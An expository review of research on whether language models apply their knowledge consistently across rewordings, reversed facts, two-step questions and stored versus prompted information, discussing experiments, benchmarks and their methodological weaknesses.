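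To test their explanation, the researchers wrote a program that compares the instruction with the labels the agent has seen so far. Once a better match seems unlikely to turn up, the program replaces the synonym with the closest label. This raised the larger GiGPO agent's success rate on instructions with replaced names from 12.1% to 57.6% without further training. The agent was clearly able to do these tasks, but it relied on the program to match the synonym to the label.

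To test more directly whether models can use their own knowledge, the researchers asked the model itself, at each step, to match the words in the instruction to an object it had seen, or to wait. With replaced names, this raised the success rate from 31.7% to 49.2% for Qwen3 14B, but only from 12.1% to 23.9% for the GiGPO agent. Asking during the task therefore helped the models use some of the knowledge they had left unused, though much less than the quiz would suggest. The GiGPO agent's training may also have made it worse at answering a question in the middle of a task.

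### Defining a concept and applying it

A definition is also a kind of rewording, since someone who understands slant rhyme should be able to move between the term, its definition and examples. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. A model shows "potemkin understanding" of a concept if it passes a test that a person could pass only by understanding the concept, but then makes mistakes that such a person would not. For example, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, failed to write lines that followed it, and then recognised that its lines didn't rhyme.

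The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. The researchers then measured how often a model that had defined a concept correctly made a mistake when using it. This "potemkin rate" was 0.40 both for writing an example of the concept and for editing one, and 0.55 for deciding whether something was an example. The first two figures are ordinary error rates, but the researchers doubled the error rate for the third task because random guessing would be right half the time. The models therefore got 27.5% of those questions wrong.

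The measure depends heavily on who decides what is correct. Mancoridis and colleagues graded the definitions themselves, and generous grading would make the gap between defining a concept and using it look larger. For the psychological concepts, behavioural scientists labelled posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting. People who can define the sunk cost fallacy perfectly may still disagree about whether such a post shows it. The researchers say that people who understood the concepts wouldn't make the errors the models show, but they base this on examples, not on a measured human error rate.

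Some failures may also come from a missing skill. To write a haiku, a model has to count syllables, and to write a rhyme, it has to know how words sound, which their spelling often doesn't show. A model may know the definition and try to use it, but lack one of these skills. Its failure then wouldn't come from not knowing that the two wordings are equivalent, or from not using that knowledge.

A second experiment avoids some of these problems because it compares a model only with itself. The researchers had a model write either an example or a non-example of a concept, then asked it in a separate conversation whether the text was an example. GPT-4o contradicted itself in 32% of cases and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in about 30%, while o3-mini did so in fewer than 2%. The inconsistent models can't have been applying one stable understanding of the concept, right or wrong, both when writing and when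 judging. But the result doesn't show whether a model erred in writing the text or in judging it.

The researchers also had models write new questions related to ones they had answered correctly, answer them, and grade the answers. The models' grades differed from the expected ones about 31% of the time. The researchers treat this as a lower bound on misunderstanding, which seems too strong. To keep models from approving everything, they also told them to write slightly wrong answers, which the grader was supposed to reject. If a model accidentally wrote a right answer instead, the procedure would count the grader's correct acceptance of it as a misunderstanding of the concept.

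### Missing and unused knowledge about patents

Wu, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *The Missing vs. Unused Knowledge Hypothesis for Language Model Bottlenecks*, tried to measure the two kinds of failure separately. They studied the opposite error, treating different things as the same, by testing whether models could tell if two similar US patents described the same invention. Llama 3.1 8B wrongly classified about 70% of pairs as the same invention.

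The researchers then had the model write six questions about each patent to help it tell the two apart. The model answered them from its own knowledge in one condition and with passages retrieved from computer science papers in another. It then judged the pair again with the questions and answers in its prompt. If the model lacked the relevant knowledge, its own answers should have helped little, while answers based on the retrieved passages should have helped a great deal.

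In a sample of 5,000 pairs, using the model's own answers removed some errors, and replacing those answers with retrieved ones removed a smaller but significant number more. Wu and colleagues conclude that most of the errors came from knowledge the model had but didn't use. Because the retrieved answers brought a further improvement, some knowledge may also have been missing.

However, the correct answer was "different" for every pair, so anything that made the model say "different" more often would look like better use of knowledge. Adding two separate sets of questions and answers could have done this just by making the patents look less alike. Even questions without answers reduced errors. The researchers suggest that questions help a model to retrieve what it knows, but the result fits both explanations. A fairer test would include pairs that describe the same invention. The researchers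 tested whether models recognise a rewritten description of the same invention, but not as part of this comparison.

These models can be biased towards one answer. When the researchers asked whether two patents were different and, separately, whether they were the same, Mistral 7B tended to answer yes to both questions, and Qwen 2.5 7B tended to answer no to both. A model that understood the questions should have given opposite answers.

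The answer key may also contain errors. Wu and colleagues treat any two granted patents as distinct inventions because examiners have reviewed both. But in the United States, an applicant can obtain several patents with nearly identical descriptions and different legal claims from one original application. If the sample includes such pairs, a model that sees only the descriptions could reasonably call them the same invention. The comparison also assumes that the retrieved passages contained the knowledge the model lacked. If they didn't, the study would underestimate the role of missing knowledge.

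The study on household agents makes a better case than the other studies that try to separate missing knowledge from unused knowledge. This is because its quiz covered the same words the agents failed on, and only a few of those words had more than one plausible reading.

### Training a model to be consistent

If a model already recognises that two wordings are equivalent, further training might teach it to act on this. Choi (2025) introduces RoParQ, a benchmark that measures how consistently models answer paraphrased multiple-choice questions, and proposes "paraphrase-aware alignment", training to make models robust to rewording. Faghih and colleagues object that multiple-choice questions limit how much an answer can vary. They also criticise recent studies of this kind for relying on average accuracy, which can hide changes in individual answers.

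Training has to reward correct answers as well as consistency, because a model can be consistent by declining to answer. When Faghih and colleagues reworded the SimpleQA questions, Llama 3.1 8B's grade changed on only 2.6% of them, but the model had declined to answer 95.9% of the original questions.

The agents show how training can also make a model less consistent. Reinforcement learning on fixed templates taught them to act when the word in the instruction matched the label on the object, and most of their gains disappeared when the word changed. Training on varied instructions could fix this, but a model could also learn each synonym as a separate cue and still fail on synonyms it hadn't seen. To show that training had produced a general ability, researchers would need to test the model on synonyms and sentence patterns they had left out of training.

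### Size and explicit reasoning

Faghih and colleagues tested six sizes of Qwen3, a 2025 model family, with and without long written reasoning before the answer. The table shows the percentage of questions on which the grade for the original wording differed from the most common grade. The first number in each cell is without reasoning and the second is with it.

| Model | SimpleQA | TruthfulQA | GSM8K | MATH-500 |
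|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 9.1 / 28.4 | 21.9 / 20.0 | 17.7 / 12.5 | 23.3 / 11.5 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 21.8 / 13.7 | 23.1 / 17.7 | 11.4 / 7.2 | 11.9 / 1.6 |
| Qwen3 4B | 20.3 / 18.8 | 19.0 / 10.9 | 5.7 / 3.8 | 7.3 / 3.0 |
| Qwen3 8B | 16.3 / 20.2 | 15.7 / 8.0 | 4.8 / 2.8 | 8.4 / 2.2 |
| Qwen3 14B | 16.3 / 19.2 | 11.7 / 9.9 | 3.3 / 3.1 | 5.6 / 2.9 |
| Qwen3 32B | 15.0 / 20.5 | 13.7 / 9.5 | 4.1 / 3.1 | 6.2 / 2.1 |

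Larger models' grades changed less often between wordings, especially in mathematics. But larger models also made fewer mistakes, which alone raises agreement. Kappa corrects for this. On GSM8K without reasoning, it works out at about 0.63 for the smallest model and 0.67 for the largest, with the other four between 0.61 and 0.71. So the larger models made far fewer errors, but whether they made one depended on the wording almost as much as it did for the smallest.

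Reasoning reduced the changes for every model size on TruthfulQA and both mathematical benchmarks. This makes sense in mathematics because a model that works through a problem step by step can reach the same calculation from different wordings. The TruthfulQA figures are less certain because the sets of questions scored with and without reasoning differ. For Qwen3 8B, for example, the researchers scored 382 questions without reasoning and 262 with it.

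On SimpleQA, reasoning increased the changes for four of the six model sizes. Even the largest model got only about 4% of the questions right, so most of the changes must have been between a wrong answer and no answer. The increase therefore doesn't show that reasoning made facts harder to retrieve. There were also too few right answers to show whether reasoning made them more stable. Rewording made the largest model lose about 14 of its 43 right answers without reasoning, and 13 of 32 with it.

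The results on concepts are just as mixed. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, contradicted its own examples in 2% of cases, compared with 6.5% for DeepSeek-V3, which answers without a separate reasoning stage. R1 was also somewhat better at recognising examples of concepts it had defined correctly. But it was no better at writing examples, and it failed 52% of the time when editing them, compared with 36% for V3.

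## Does the limit apply only to stored knowledge?

Many of the failures described so far involve facts that a model had to recall from its weights. Models often did much better when the fact was in the prompt. GPT-3 could reverse a statement it had just read but not one it had learned in training, and Gemini 2.0 Flash answered nearly all the cross-language questions once it could read the source article. *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) describes models in general as flexible with information in context and brittle with knowledge in the weights. If this is right, the limit may be specific to tacit knowledge, because stored facts, unlike facts in the prompt, are not written out as sentences.

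However, these comparisons usually change more than where the model gets the fact. A prompt may contain a single relevant statement, while a fine-tuned model has learned hundreds and has to find the right one. A fair test would use the same set of facts for prompting and for fine-tuning.

### The same facts in the weights and in the prompt

Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, ran such a test on Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small Google model from 2024. They fine-tuned one copy of the model on a set of documents and put the same documents in the prompt of another copy that had not been fine-tuned on them. To score each question, they checked which of several candidate answers the model assigned the highest probability. The candidates were not in the prompt, so the model could not work backwards from a list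 of options.

The researchers invented most of the words so that the model couldn't already know the facts. One set of documents contained 100 comparisons such as "femp are more dangerous than glon", each with ten different introductions. The model then had to choose between "glon are less dangerous than femp" and "glon are more dangerous than femp". Another set contained 69 pairs of premises, such as "All glon are yomp" and "All troff are glon", which together imply that all troff are yomp.

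The largest set described 110 categories of animals and objects in 2,200 short articles. Its structure came from the real world, but nonsense words replaced the nouns, verbs and adjectives, so dogs became "gruds" and mammals became "abmes". The researchers also used the invented celebrities from the original reversal experiments.

On the celebrities, the model was almost perfect with the facts in its prompt but scored close to zero after fine-tuning, below the 25% expected from guessing among the four candidate names. The researchers explain that the fine-tuned model always chose names it had learned to produce in training, whatever the description. The training text gave some other celebrities in both orders, which taught the model to produce their names. The score near zero therefore partly reflects this bias. Berglund and colleagues' finding that the right name was no more probable than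 a random wrong one seems a better measure of what the model had failed to learn.

The prompt gave a smaller advantage on the nonsense comparisons. The unfamiliar words may be why, since replacing the celebrities' names with nonsense also made the model much worse at using the facts in its prompt. On the pairs of premises, fine-tuning did better than chance but much worse than the prompt. Lampinen and colleagues suspect that some of these inferences follow simple word patterns. A model trained often on "All X include Y" and "All Y include Z" may assign a high probability to "All X include Z" without reasoning about it.

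Fine-tuning came closer on the large set of articles, and sometimes did as well or better:

- The fine-tuned model reversed some facts, with accuracy above chance. Other facts in the articles may have helped. If a model has learned that birds include eagles and also that eagles have wings, the wings give it another reason to connect eagles with birds.
- For some categories, the articles stated only the parent category, and the model had to infer everything else. This was hard in both conditions, and having the articles in the prompt hardly helped.
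- Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B, a smaller model, did worse on some tests with the articles in its prompt than after fine-tuning, including the tests that required combining two facts.

The prompt was also at a disadvantage on the largest sets, where it contained only an eighth of the documents, since the researchers had found that longer prompts interfered with the model's answers. In a preliminary test, they taught the model an invented mathematical procedure from examples. Accuracy rose with the number of examples when the model was fine-tuned on them, but stayed about the same when they were in the prompt, so the prompt's advantage was mostly limited to small numbers of examples.

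The study supports the view that models use facts more flexibly in context, but only on average. It covers two related models, both old by current standards.

### Adding the model's own inferences to its training

Lampinen and colleagues then used what the model could do in context to improve its training text. They prompted a model to rephrase and reverse each sentence, so that "trillips are taller than zax" also produced "zax are shorter than trillips". They also gave it the whole collection along with one document and asked it to write out everything that followed from the document. After fine-tuning on the original text and the additions, Gemini 1.5 Flash did about as well on the reversed celebrity facts as it did when the facts were in its prompt, and it often did better on the large set of articles.

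This result is useful to developers, but it doesn't show that the model became better at reversing stored facts. The reversal took place in context, before training, and the model then learned the reversed sentence like any other. *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute* (2026) reports that such additions did not help at all with a new body of knowledge that had no additions of its own. The extra text gives the model more facts, much as Golovneva and colleagues' reversed text did, but not a general ability to use facts in new ways.

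Developers also have to decide which inferences to add. They could rewrite every document about David Guetta with "Jack Back" in place of his name, but doing this for every alias of every entity would multiply the training text, and most of the new sentences would never be useful.

### Latent learning

In the 1920s, psychologists noticed that rats learn things about a maze that they have no use for at the time. A rat that is neither hungry nor thirsty will walk past food and water. If it later returns to the maze hungry, it runs straight to the food. Psychologists call this latent learning. In *Latent learning*, Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues (2025) argue that language models mostly lack this ability and that the reversal curse is one result.

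Their argument distinguishes a text *x*, a task *t* and the correct answer *f*(*x*, *t*). Suppose that a model trains on "Plato taught Aristotle" together with the question "Who did Plato teach?" The same text also answers another question, *t*′: "Who taught Aristotle?" Training adjusts the weights to produce *f*(*x*, *t*), and nothing in it directly rewards storing the text in a form that would later yield *f*(*x*, *t*′). The researchers predict the following results:

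| | Who did Plato teach? | Who taught Aristotle? |
|---|---|---|
| "Plato taught Aristotle" is in the prompt | Correct | Correct |
| The sentence was only in the training text | Correct | Usually wrong |

This limit does not apply to information in the context, because training rewards using that information flexibly. When a document states a fact and later restates it the other way round, a model that can reverse the fact will predict the later sentence better. Over many documents, the model learns a general skill of using whatever came earlier in the text. But when the model stores a fact in its weights, training only requires it to predict the sentence as written.

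To test this, the researchers trained small networks from scratch on 4,096 artificial codes, each of which replaced 40 input symbols with others. Some training documents defined a code by listing its pairs of symbols, and others showed it in use. For some codes, certain pairs appeared in the definition but never in the examples of use. The networks could recite these definitions. They could also apply the missing pairs when the definition was in the prompt, but almost always failed without it.

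This experiment resembles the problem of aliases. A line in a codebook defines one symbol as standing for another, and the network had learned to state these definitions but could not act on them. GPT-4.1-mini showed a similar gap when it accepted paraphrases but then answered them inconsistently, though the codebook experiment controls everything the network had seen.

A second experiment used 20,000 facts about 1,000 invented entities. The training text also included 19,800 of them in reverse, but the network scored close to zero at reversing the other 200. Golovneva and colleagues had found the same failure with half the facts reversed. Since the network still failed after seeing 99% of the reversals, it evidently stored each one separately.

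### Bringing the training text back

Lampinen and colleagues propose giving a model something like episodic memory, the memory of particular events. The system keeps its training documents and puts relevant ones back into the prompt, so the model can read the information instead of relying on stored knowledge. With this retrieval, the networks did very well on both the missing pairs of symbols and the reversed facts. Irrelevant documents helped little, so the improvement did not come merely from having more text.

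Retrieval worked less well for an agent that moved through mazes. The agent had practised finding 15 of the 20 objects in each maze and had often passed the other five. Retrieving earlier episodes helped it find those five, but it was still much worse at finding them than the 15 it had practised. Finding an object takes a long series of correct moves, not just one recalled fact.

The researchers also made retrieval artificially easy by choosing the documents themselves and always including at least one relevant document. In practice, a system has to find relevant documents, and aliases make that harder. A search for "Jack Back" may miss a document that mentions only David Guetta, so the system would need the link between the names before it could retrieve the fact.

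How well retrieval worked also depended on the network's training. When no training document stated a fact in both directions, the network with retrieval answered only about 12% of the reversed questions correctly. The figure for the codes was about 6%. A model therefore needs training in drawing that kind of inference from a text, even when it has access to the fact.

*Physics of Language Models* (2026) gives a stronger example. It tested models with up to 8 billion weights, trained on up to a trillion tokens. The prompt listed three people's birth years, identified which of them shared a birth year with each of three new people, and asked when one of the new people was born. No model reliably beat the 33.3% expected from guessing, and rewording the prompt made no difference. The prompt contained every fact the models needed, but they did not reliably treat two birth years as equal.

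The limit does not apply only to stored knowledge, since models can also fail to use an equivalence in their prompt, especially when they are small or have had less training. But ordinary training can teach models a general skill for using information in the prompt, whereas in the experiments on reversal, each stored fact needed its own training.

### Combining two stored facts

A question about an alias may require two steps. Suppose a model learned from one document that Jack Back is David Guetta and from another that Guetta is a DJ. To answer what Jack Back does for a living, it has to identify him as Guetta and then recall Guetta's occupation. Researchers call this two-hop reasoning. A model that had merged the two names into one internal state would not need the first step, but training may not merge them.

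In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) tested whether models can take both steps without writing anything down. They invented 693 trios of two spouses and a city. In one, Russ is married to Hay, and Hay was born in a city called Showing. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o on the two facts about each trio, which appeared in separate documents. For 450 of the trios, the training text also included a question combining the two facts, such as "In which city was Russ's spouse born?", with its answer. They then asked the models the same kind of question about the other 243 trios.

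All four models recalled the individual facts, and they usually answered the combined question correctly if they could reason in writing first. When they had to answer immediately, they did no better than chance. In the two models whose probabilities the researchers could measure, the right city was about as improbable as a city from another trio.

The order of the layers doesn't seem to explain the failure on its own. A model processes text from the lowest layer to the highest, so it can't use the first fact to look up the second if the second is stored lower down. But if facts were spread evenly over the layers, about half the pairs would be in the right order by chance, and accuracy should have been around 50%. The researchers also trained Llama 3 8B to store the first facts in lower layers than the second, and this didn't help. Training it to represent Hay internally as it read "Russ's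 spouse" didn't help either.

Llama 3 8B had some success when both facts were in the prompt or in the same training document. The same-document result is weaker evidence of two-step reasoning, because a model trained on text that mentions Russ and Showing together can learn to connect them directly.

The most informative experiment tested whether a model could combine a new fact with an old one. For example, the researchers trained Llama 3 8B on the favourite programming languages of invented people, then asked who created a certain person's favourite language. The model could recall over 99% of the new facts and about 65% of the old ones, and it answered roughly 20% of the combined questions correctly without written reasoning. Assuming it could answer only when it could recall both facts, it succeeded on perhaps three in ten of those questions. This shows that a model can combine facts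 it learned separately, but not reliably.

Balesni and colleagues suggest that a model represents Hay in one way when it has to produce the name and in another when it starts from the name, so the result of the first step would be in the wrong form for the second. A real programming language often appears in both roles in ordinary text, which might make its two representations more compatible, but the researchers do not explain the difference between new and old facts. If this guess is right, models will probably do better with an obscure alias of a famous person than with two obscure names for an obscure person.

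Tests on real facts have to rule out the possibility that a model answers correctly by association alone. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues give the example of naming the country that hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. A model may answer "United States" only because the country and the actress often appear together. The researchers therefore leave out questions whose starting point, such as Johansson, may have appeared in the same training text as the answer.

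Newer models do much better on real facts. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, asked questions such as which element's atomic number equals Tesla's age at death. Answering immediately, Gemini 3 Pro got 60% of two-step questions and 34% of three-step questions right, compared with 31% and 7% for Claude Opus 4. *Think Fast* (2026) reports that the strongest models can reliably track data over five or six steps in a lookup task without written reasoning. *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (2026) attempts to eliminate the two-step failure. The results with invented couples are therefore better evidence of how 2024 models handled newly learned facts than of a permanent limit.

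### What written reasoning adds

Written reasoning helps with two-step questions because it puts the answer to the first step in the model's context. Once a model has written that Russ is married to Hay, the second step becomes an ordinary question about Hay. In the same way, a model that wrote "Jack Back is David Guetta" could then recall Guetta's occupation.

This doesn't work directly for a reversed fact, because the model can't take the first step. *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute* describes a workaround. The researchers trained a model on examples of reasoning that proposed possible answers and checked each one. When asked who composed "Abyssal Melodies", such a model can list names from its training, recall what it learned about each, and stop at Uriah Hawthorne. Every check can run in the trained direction, from the name to the description, as with multiple-choice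 questions.

In *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute*, the method produced some correct answers about the original celebrity facts, but putting the facts in the prompt still worked best. Models often made mistakes when checking their own candidate names. The method also depends on the right name being among them, which is easier with a few dozen invented celebrities than with every composer in a model's training text.

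Calderon and colleagues' experiments suggest how much reasoning can improve recall in stronger models. By their measure, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95% to 98% of the Wikipedia facts tested. The models failed to recall between a quarter and a third of all the facts without reasoning, and 11% to 12% with it. This measure of recall is strict. A model has to answer two direct and two reverse questions about a fact, so one that could use the fact in only one direction would count as failing to recall it.

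Reasoning helped most with the facts that were hardest to recall. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 94.5% of the facts from rarely read Wikipedia pages and 99.5% of those from popular pages, but without reasoning it recalled only 63.3% of the stored rare facts and 84.6% of the stored popular ones. Reasoning raised recall by about 20 percentage points for the rare facts and 11 for the popular ones. In models trained to reason, reasoning recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that a model had stored but not recalled, and at most 20% of those the model had apparently not stored. Calderon and colleagues take this as evidence that reasoning mainly retrieves facts instead of deriving them. But the result could also fit derivation, because a model needs related facts to derive an answer, and it has probably stored fewer of those when it has not stored the fact itself.

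Gekhman and colleagues identify two ways reasoning improves recall. Writing down related facts makes the right answer easier to retrieve, which fits the idea that reasoning moves knowledge into the context. Producing extra tokens also gives the model more computation before it answers, which helps even when those tokens state no relevant facts.

Models also seem to recall less of their stored knowledge than they could. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) found that telling GPT-OSS-20B, an openly published reasoning model, to think step by step raised its recall by 1.1 and 1.3 percentage points on two sets of factual questions. The same instruction didn't help on mathematics, where these models have had much more training in reasoning. Reinforcement learning on factual questions increased how much of their stored knowledge models recalled.

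### Which contents are open to many uses

A model can also use information that it has recalled but not written down, as the two-step successes show. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, July 2026) examines which of a model's internal contents are available in this way. The idea comes from global workspace theory in neuroscience, which holds that the brain does most of its processing automatically, but that a small part of its contents becomes available for speech, planning and deliberate reasoning. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) contrasts these contents with automatic processes, such as those that adjust a reader's posture or turn lines on a screen into words.

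MindBlog's *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?* (2026) describes the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, a tool researchers built to measure how a pattern of internal activity affects a model's later output, averaged over many contexts. The lens identifies the concepts that the model is ready to put into words, which together form what the researchers call the J-space. They argue that the contents of the J-space are available for report, reasoning and flexible use, while most other processing remains automatic. Dehaene and Naccache's *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026) places the J-space in a band of intermediate layers. The two neuroscientists discussed the work with one of the researchers while it was still being revised, partly in response to their questions.

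The lens selects contents by their effect on output, so we should expect a model to be able to report them. The more interesting claim is that the model also uses the same contents for reasoning and other tasks. This resembles Stich and Gareth Evans's contrast between beliefs, which can be used for many purposes, and tacit states, which can be used for few. A fact from either the prompt or the weights could be widely usable if it reached the J-space and have only narrow effects if it didn't, so the boundary wouldn't depend on the fact's source.

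This suggests a test for aliases that doesn't rely only on the model's answers. Researchers could check whether the concept of David Guetta appears in the J-space when a model reads "Jack Back", and whether inserting it there changes the model's answer from "actor" to "DJ".

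## Do the cures for the reversal curse produce one stored fact or two?

A library can keep two sets of catalogue cards, one sorted by author and one by title. Readers can look up a book either way, but each book has two cards, and if a librarian corrects only one, the other is still wrong. A database with a single record for each book can also be searched by author or title, and one correction changes the results of both searches.

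Reverse training, bidirectional training and the identity bridge all help language models answer more reversed questions, but the scores don't show whether a model has one entry for each fact or a separate entry for each direction. The difference matters for whether a model treats "A is B" and "B is A" as equivalent, because causal systematicity requires both answers to come from a common cause. A model with separate entries doesn't meet that condition, even if it answers every question correctly.

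### Training that hides the right words

Coda-Forno and colleagues looked for this difference in models trained with BERT-style masking and in models trained with masked fine-tuning, which adapts that method to models that read from left to right. In masked fine-tuning, the model reads a copy of a sentence with some words hidden and learns to predict the complete sentence that follows. If ">" stands for a relation, the model might read "[mask] > B" and then have to predict "A > B", so it can use B to work out A.

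They used four datasets. They trained small networks from scratch on Simple Reversal, which contains the 20,000 three-token facts from the research on latent learning. They fine-tuned BERT-Large, which has 340 million weights, and Gemma 3 4B on the other three, which contained nonsense comparisons, invented celebrities and a hierarchy of nonsense categories. The training text gave some facts in both directions and others in only one, and the researchers tested the models on the facts given in only one direction. The table shows reverse accuracy on three of the datasets, and the pattern on the fourth was similar.

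| Dataset | Next-token prediction | BERT-style masking | Masked fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple Reversal | Near 0% | 100% | 99.5% |
| Nonsense comparisons | Near 0% | 60.2% | 16.7% |
| Invented celebrities | Near 0% | 86.4% | 45.0% |

The last two columns don't show which method is better on the language datasets, because BERT and Gemma differ in much more than their training method.

The researchers then repeated the training without ever hiding A, the entity that a reversed question asks for. Accuracy fell to 0% on all three datasets. With masked fine-tuning, the model still had to write A in the complete sentence, but it could copy A from the masked version before it, so it never had to work out A from B.

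Storing the two directions of a fact separately would explain this. In the one-layer model from *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse*, for example, the links from A to B and from B to A are separate numbers, so training the model only to predict B from A need not strengthen the link from B to A.

In another experiment, Coda-Forno and colleagues hid A and the relation but never B, so the model could always see B when it predicted A. Afterwards it could never complete "A >" with B, although it had seen that exact sentence throughout training. This is the clearest behavioural sign in the paper that a model can learn one direction without learning the other. The researchers note that developers often train chatbots to predict only the answers in sample conversations, which may similarly leave models less able to produce what appears only in the questions.

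On Simple Reversal, BERT-style masking succeeded reliably only if training hid both A and B. This fits less well with the idea that the two entries are fully independent, because practice in predicting B then shouldn't affect how well the model predicts A.

### Looking for a link inside the network

Coda-Forno and colleagues also compared the activity in the models' MLPs just before the models answered. They measured the cosine distance between activity vectors, which is 0 when two vectors point the same way and 1 when they are at right angles. If a model used one record for both directions of a fact, the vectors for "A > ?" and "B < ?" should be closer together than those for unrelated facts.

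Averaged over 20 facts, the reverse fact stayed far from the forward fact in both kinds of model. After BERT-style masking, it was about as far from it as an unrelated fact. But some distance is unavoidable, because the two questions share no token and have different answers. Facts with the same source or the same relation do share a question token, so the only fair comparison is with unrelated facts.

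Two distant vectors can still be related by a regular step, like the one from "king" to "queen". The researchers looked for such a step between a fact and its reverse by subtracting each reverse fact's vector from its forward fact's vector. They did the same for pairs of different facts, then trained a linear probe to tell the two kinds of difference apart. The probe was a logistic regression, which multiplies each coordinate by a weight and adds up the results. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

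After masked fine-tuning, the probe couldn't distinguish a step to the reverse fact from a step to an unrelated one. After BERT-style masking, it mainly confused steps to the reverse fact with steps to other facts about the same source. The researchers conclude that both kinds of model probably store a fact and its reverse as two entries, though they acknowledge that the probe would miss a systematic nonlinear link between them.

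The probe would also miss some linear links. Suppose a model stores the entity named in the question in the first half of a vector and the answer in the second half, so the forward fact is (A, B) and the reverse is (B, A). Swapping the halves is a linear operation that works for every fact. The difference between the vectors is (A − B, B − A), which averages zero over many facts if the same entities fill both places equally often. Differences between unrelated facts also average zero, and logistic regression can't distinguish two equally large groups with the same average. The probe can detect something like a fixed shift, but its failure is only weak evidence against a shared record.

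The researchers also checked that the models hadn't just learned to associate A with B. When prompted with "B >", which puts B in A's place in the forward relation, the models never answered A. The researchers accept that BERT-style training could therefore count as latent learning, judged by behaviour alone. The check is less informative on Simple Reversal, where every entity seems to have its own forward facts, so the model had probably learned a different correct answer to "B >".

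### Changing one direction and checking the other

A more direct test is to edit a fact in one direction and see whether the model's answer changes in the other. Guo, Mao and Guo (2026) ran this test in *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* on two masked diffusion models, LLaDA-8B and Dream-7B. They used a version of ROME to write new facts into the weights in the forward direction, and about 95% of these edits worked. But on reversed questions, the score for the new answer barely moved, from 22.4% to 22.5% in LLaDA and from 20.3% to 20.1% in Dream. When they also wrote in the reverse direction, the scores rose to 42.0% in LLaDA and 73.0% in Dream.

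ROME's formula gives the fraction of an edit that another question triggers. In LLaDA, this fraction was about 0.6 for paraphrases but only 0.08 for reversed questions. The two directions weren't completely separate, though. When the models had to judge a reversed fact instead of producing the answer, the forward edit improved their scores by 8 percentage points in LLaDA and 14 in Dream. An edit may also create a new one-way entry even if the original fact had links in both directions.

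*Bilinear representation mitigates reversal curse and enables consistent model editing* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2025) found the opposite in small models trained from scratch. The training text described 1,000 invented families of ten people, using eight relations such as husband, wife, father and son. For half the families, it omitted the father and mother relations, so the models had to infer them from the other facts.

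With little weight decay, every model failed on the missing facts. With more, some models got nearly all of them right, while others still failed. The researchers then chose one model that had succeeded and one that had failed, and fine-tuned a single layer in each to teach it new husbands for 50 women.

Both models learned the new husbands. The edit usually also changed the successful model's answers about whose wife the woman was and who her children's father was, but it almost never changed the other model's answers to these questions. The training text had given every fact about the edited families in both directions. A model could have learned that text by storing each fact as two separate entries, so the spread of the edits is good evidence that the successful model had connected them.

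The researchers suggest how one record could serve both directions. If **s** and **o** are the vectors for two people and M is a matrix for the relation "husband", a score for whether the relation holds is

sᵀMo = oᵀMᵀs

The right-hand side starts from the other person and uses Mᵀ, which is M with its rows and columns exchanged. Both directions can therefore use the same two vectors and the same matrix. In the successful model's middle layers, a matrix fitted to husbands and then transposed identified wives well. A fixed shift from one person's vector to the other's worked much worse overall, which is another reason not to read too much into the linear probe.

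These models had only 206 million weights and were trained on text far more regular than ordinary writing. Everyone in a family shared a middle and last name, so a model that recognised the family had only three husbands to choose from. The researchers say they haven't shown that large language models store facts in this form.

### Entries tied to a form of question

Direction may not be the only thing that divides a fact into several entries. He, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *DiffER*, trained LLaDA-8B on statements of the form "A's parent is B" and then on answering "A's parent is whom?" They tested it with four questions:

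| Question | Correct answer | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Who is A's parent? | B | 92.0% |
| Whose child is A? | B | 24.5% |
| Who is B's child? | A | 46.7% |
| Whose parent is B? | A | 24.9% |

"Whose child is A?" names the same person as the training question and has the same answer, so the model doesn't have to go from B to A to answer it. Yet the model did worse on it than on "Who is B's child?" The form of the question seems to have mattered more than the direction. A model like this may store more than two entries for one fact, or it may store one entry that it can reach only through certain wordings.

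The researchers attribute 27% of the errors to split names. The model treats a name such as "Harry Potter" as separate tokens and may hide or restore only one of them. Their remedy, which includes hiding whole names at once, raised accuracy on "Who is B's child?" only from 46.7% to 49.8%.

### One embedding for each concept

*Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?* gives names a much larger role. Its experiments used transformers, the type of network behind most language models, with a design based on GPT-2 and ordinary next-token prediction. At first the researchers removed names altogether. They gave every person and every relation its own embedding, a vector adjusted during training, so the model never had to put an entity together from words.

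The training data covered six pairs of inverse relations. For one group of entities, it contained every fact in both directions, so that the model could learn how the relations correspond. For a second group, it contained only one direction of each fact, and the model was tested on the other.

The researchers scored the results by mean reciprocal rank, which is the average over all questions of 1 divided by the rank a model gives the correct answer. A correct answer ranked first scores 1, and one ranked tenth scores 1/10. The mean ranged from 0.81 to 0.975 for models with 1 to 18 layers and 2,500 to 100,000 entities in the first group. These scores are slightly inflated because they come from whichever saved version of each model did best on the test, but a model that guessed among thousands of entities would score close to zero.

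The researchers then gave each entity a name of two tokens, like a first name and a last name. Ten entities shared each token, but every combination was unique. Models trained in the usual way now scored 0.0%, regardless of depth.

The entities' names determined the results in these experiments, but giving each entity a single token isn't always enough. The entities in Simple Reversal are also single tokens, and next-token prediction still scored near zero, even though the training text included 99% of the reversed facts. *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?* trained its models for three million steps and usually gave them many more entities to learn from. Either difference could matter, as could weight decay.

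### Inconsistency and entanglement

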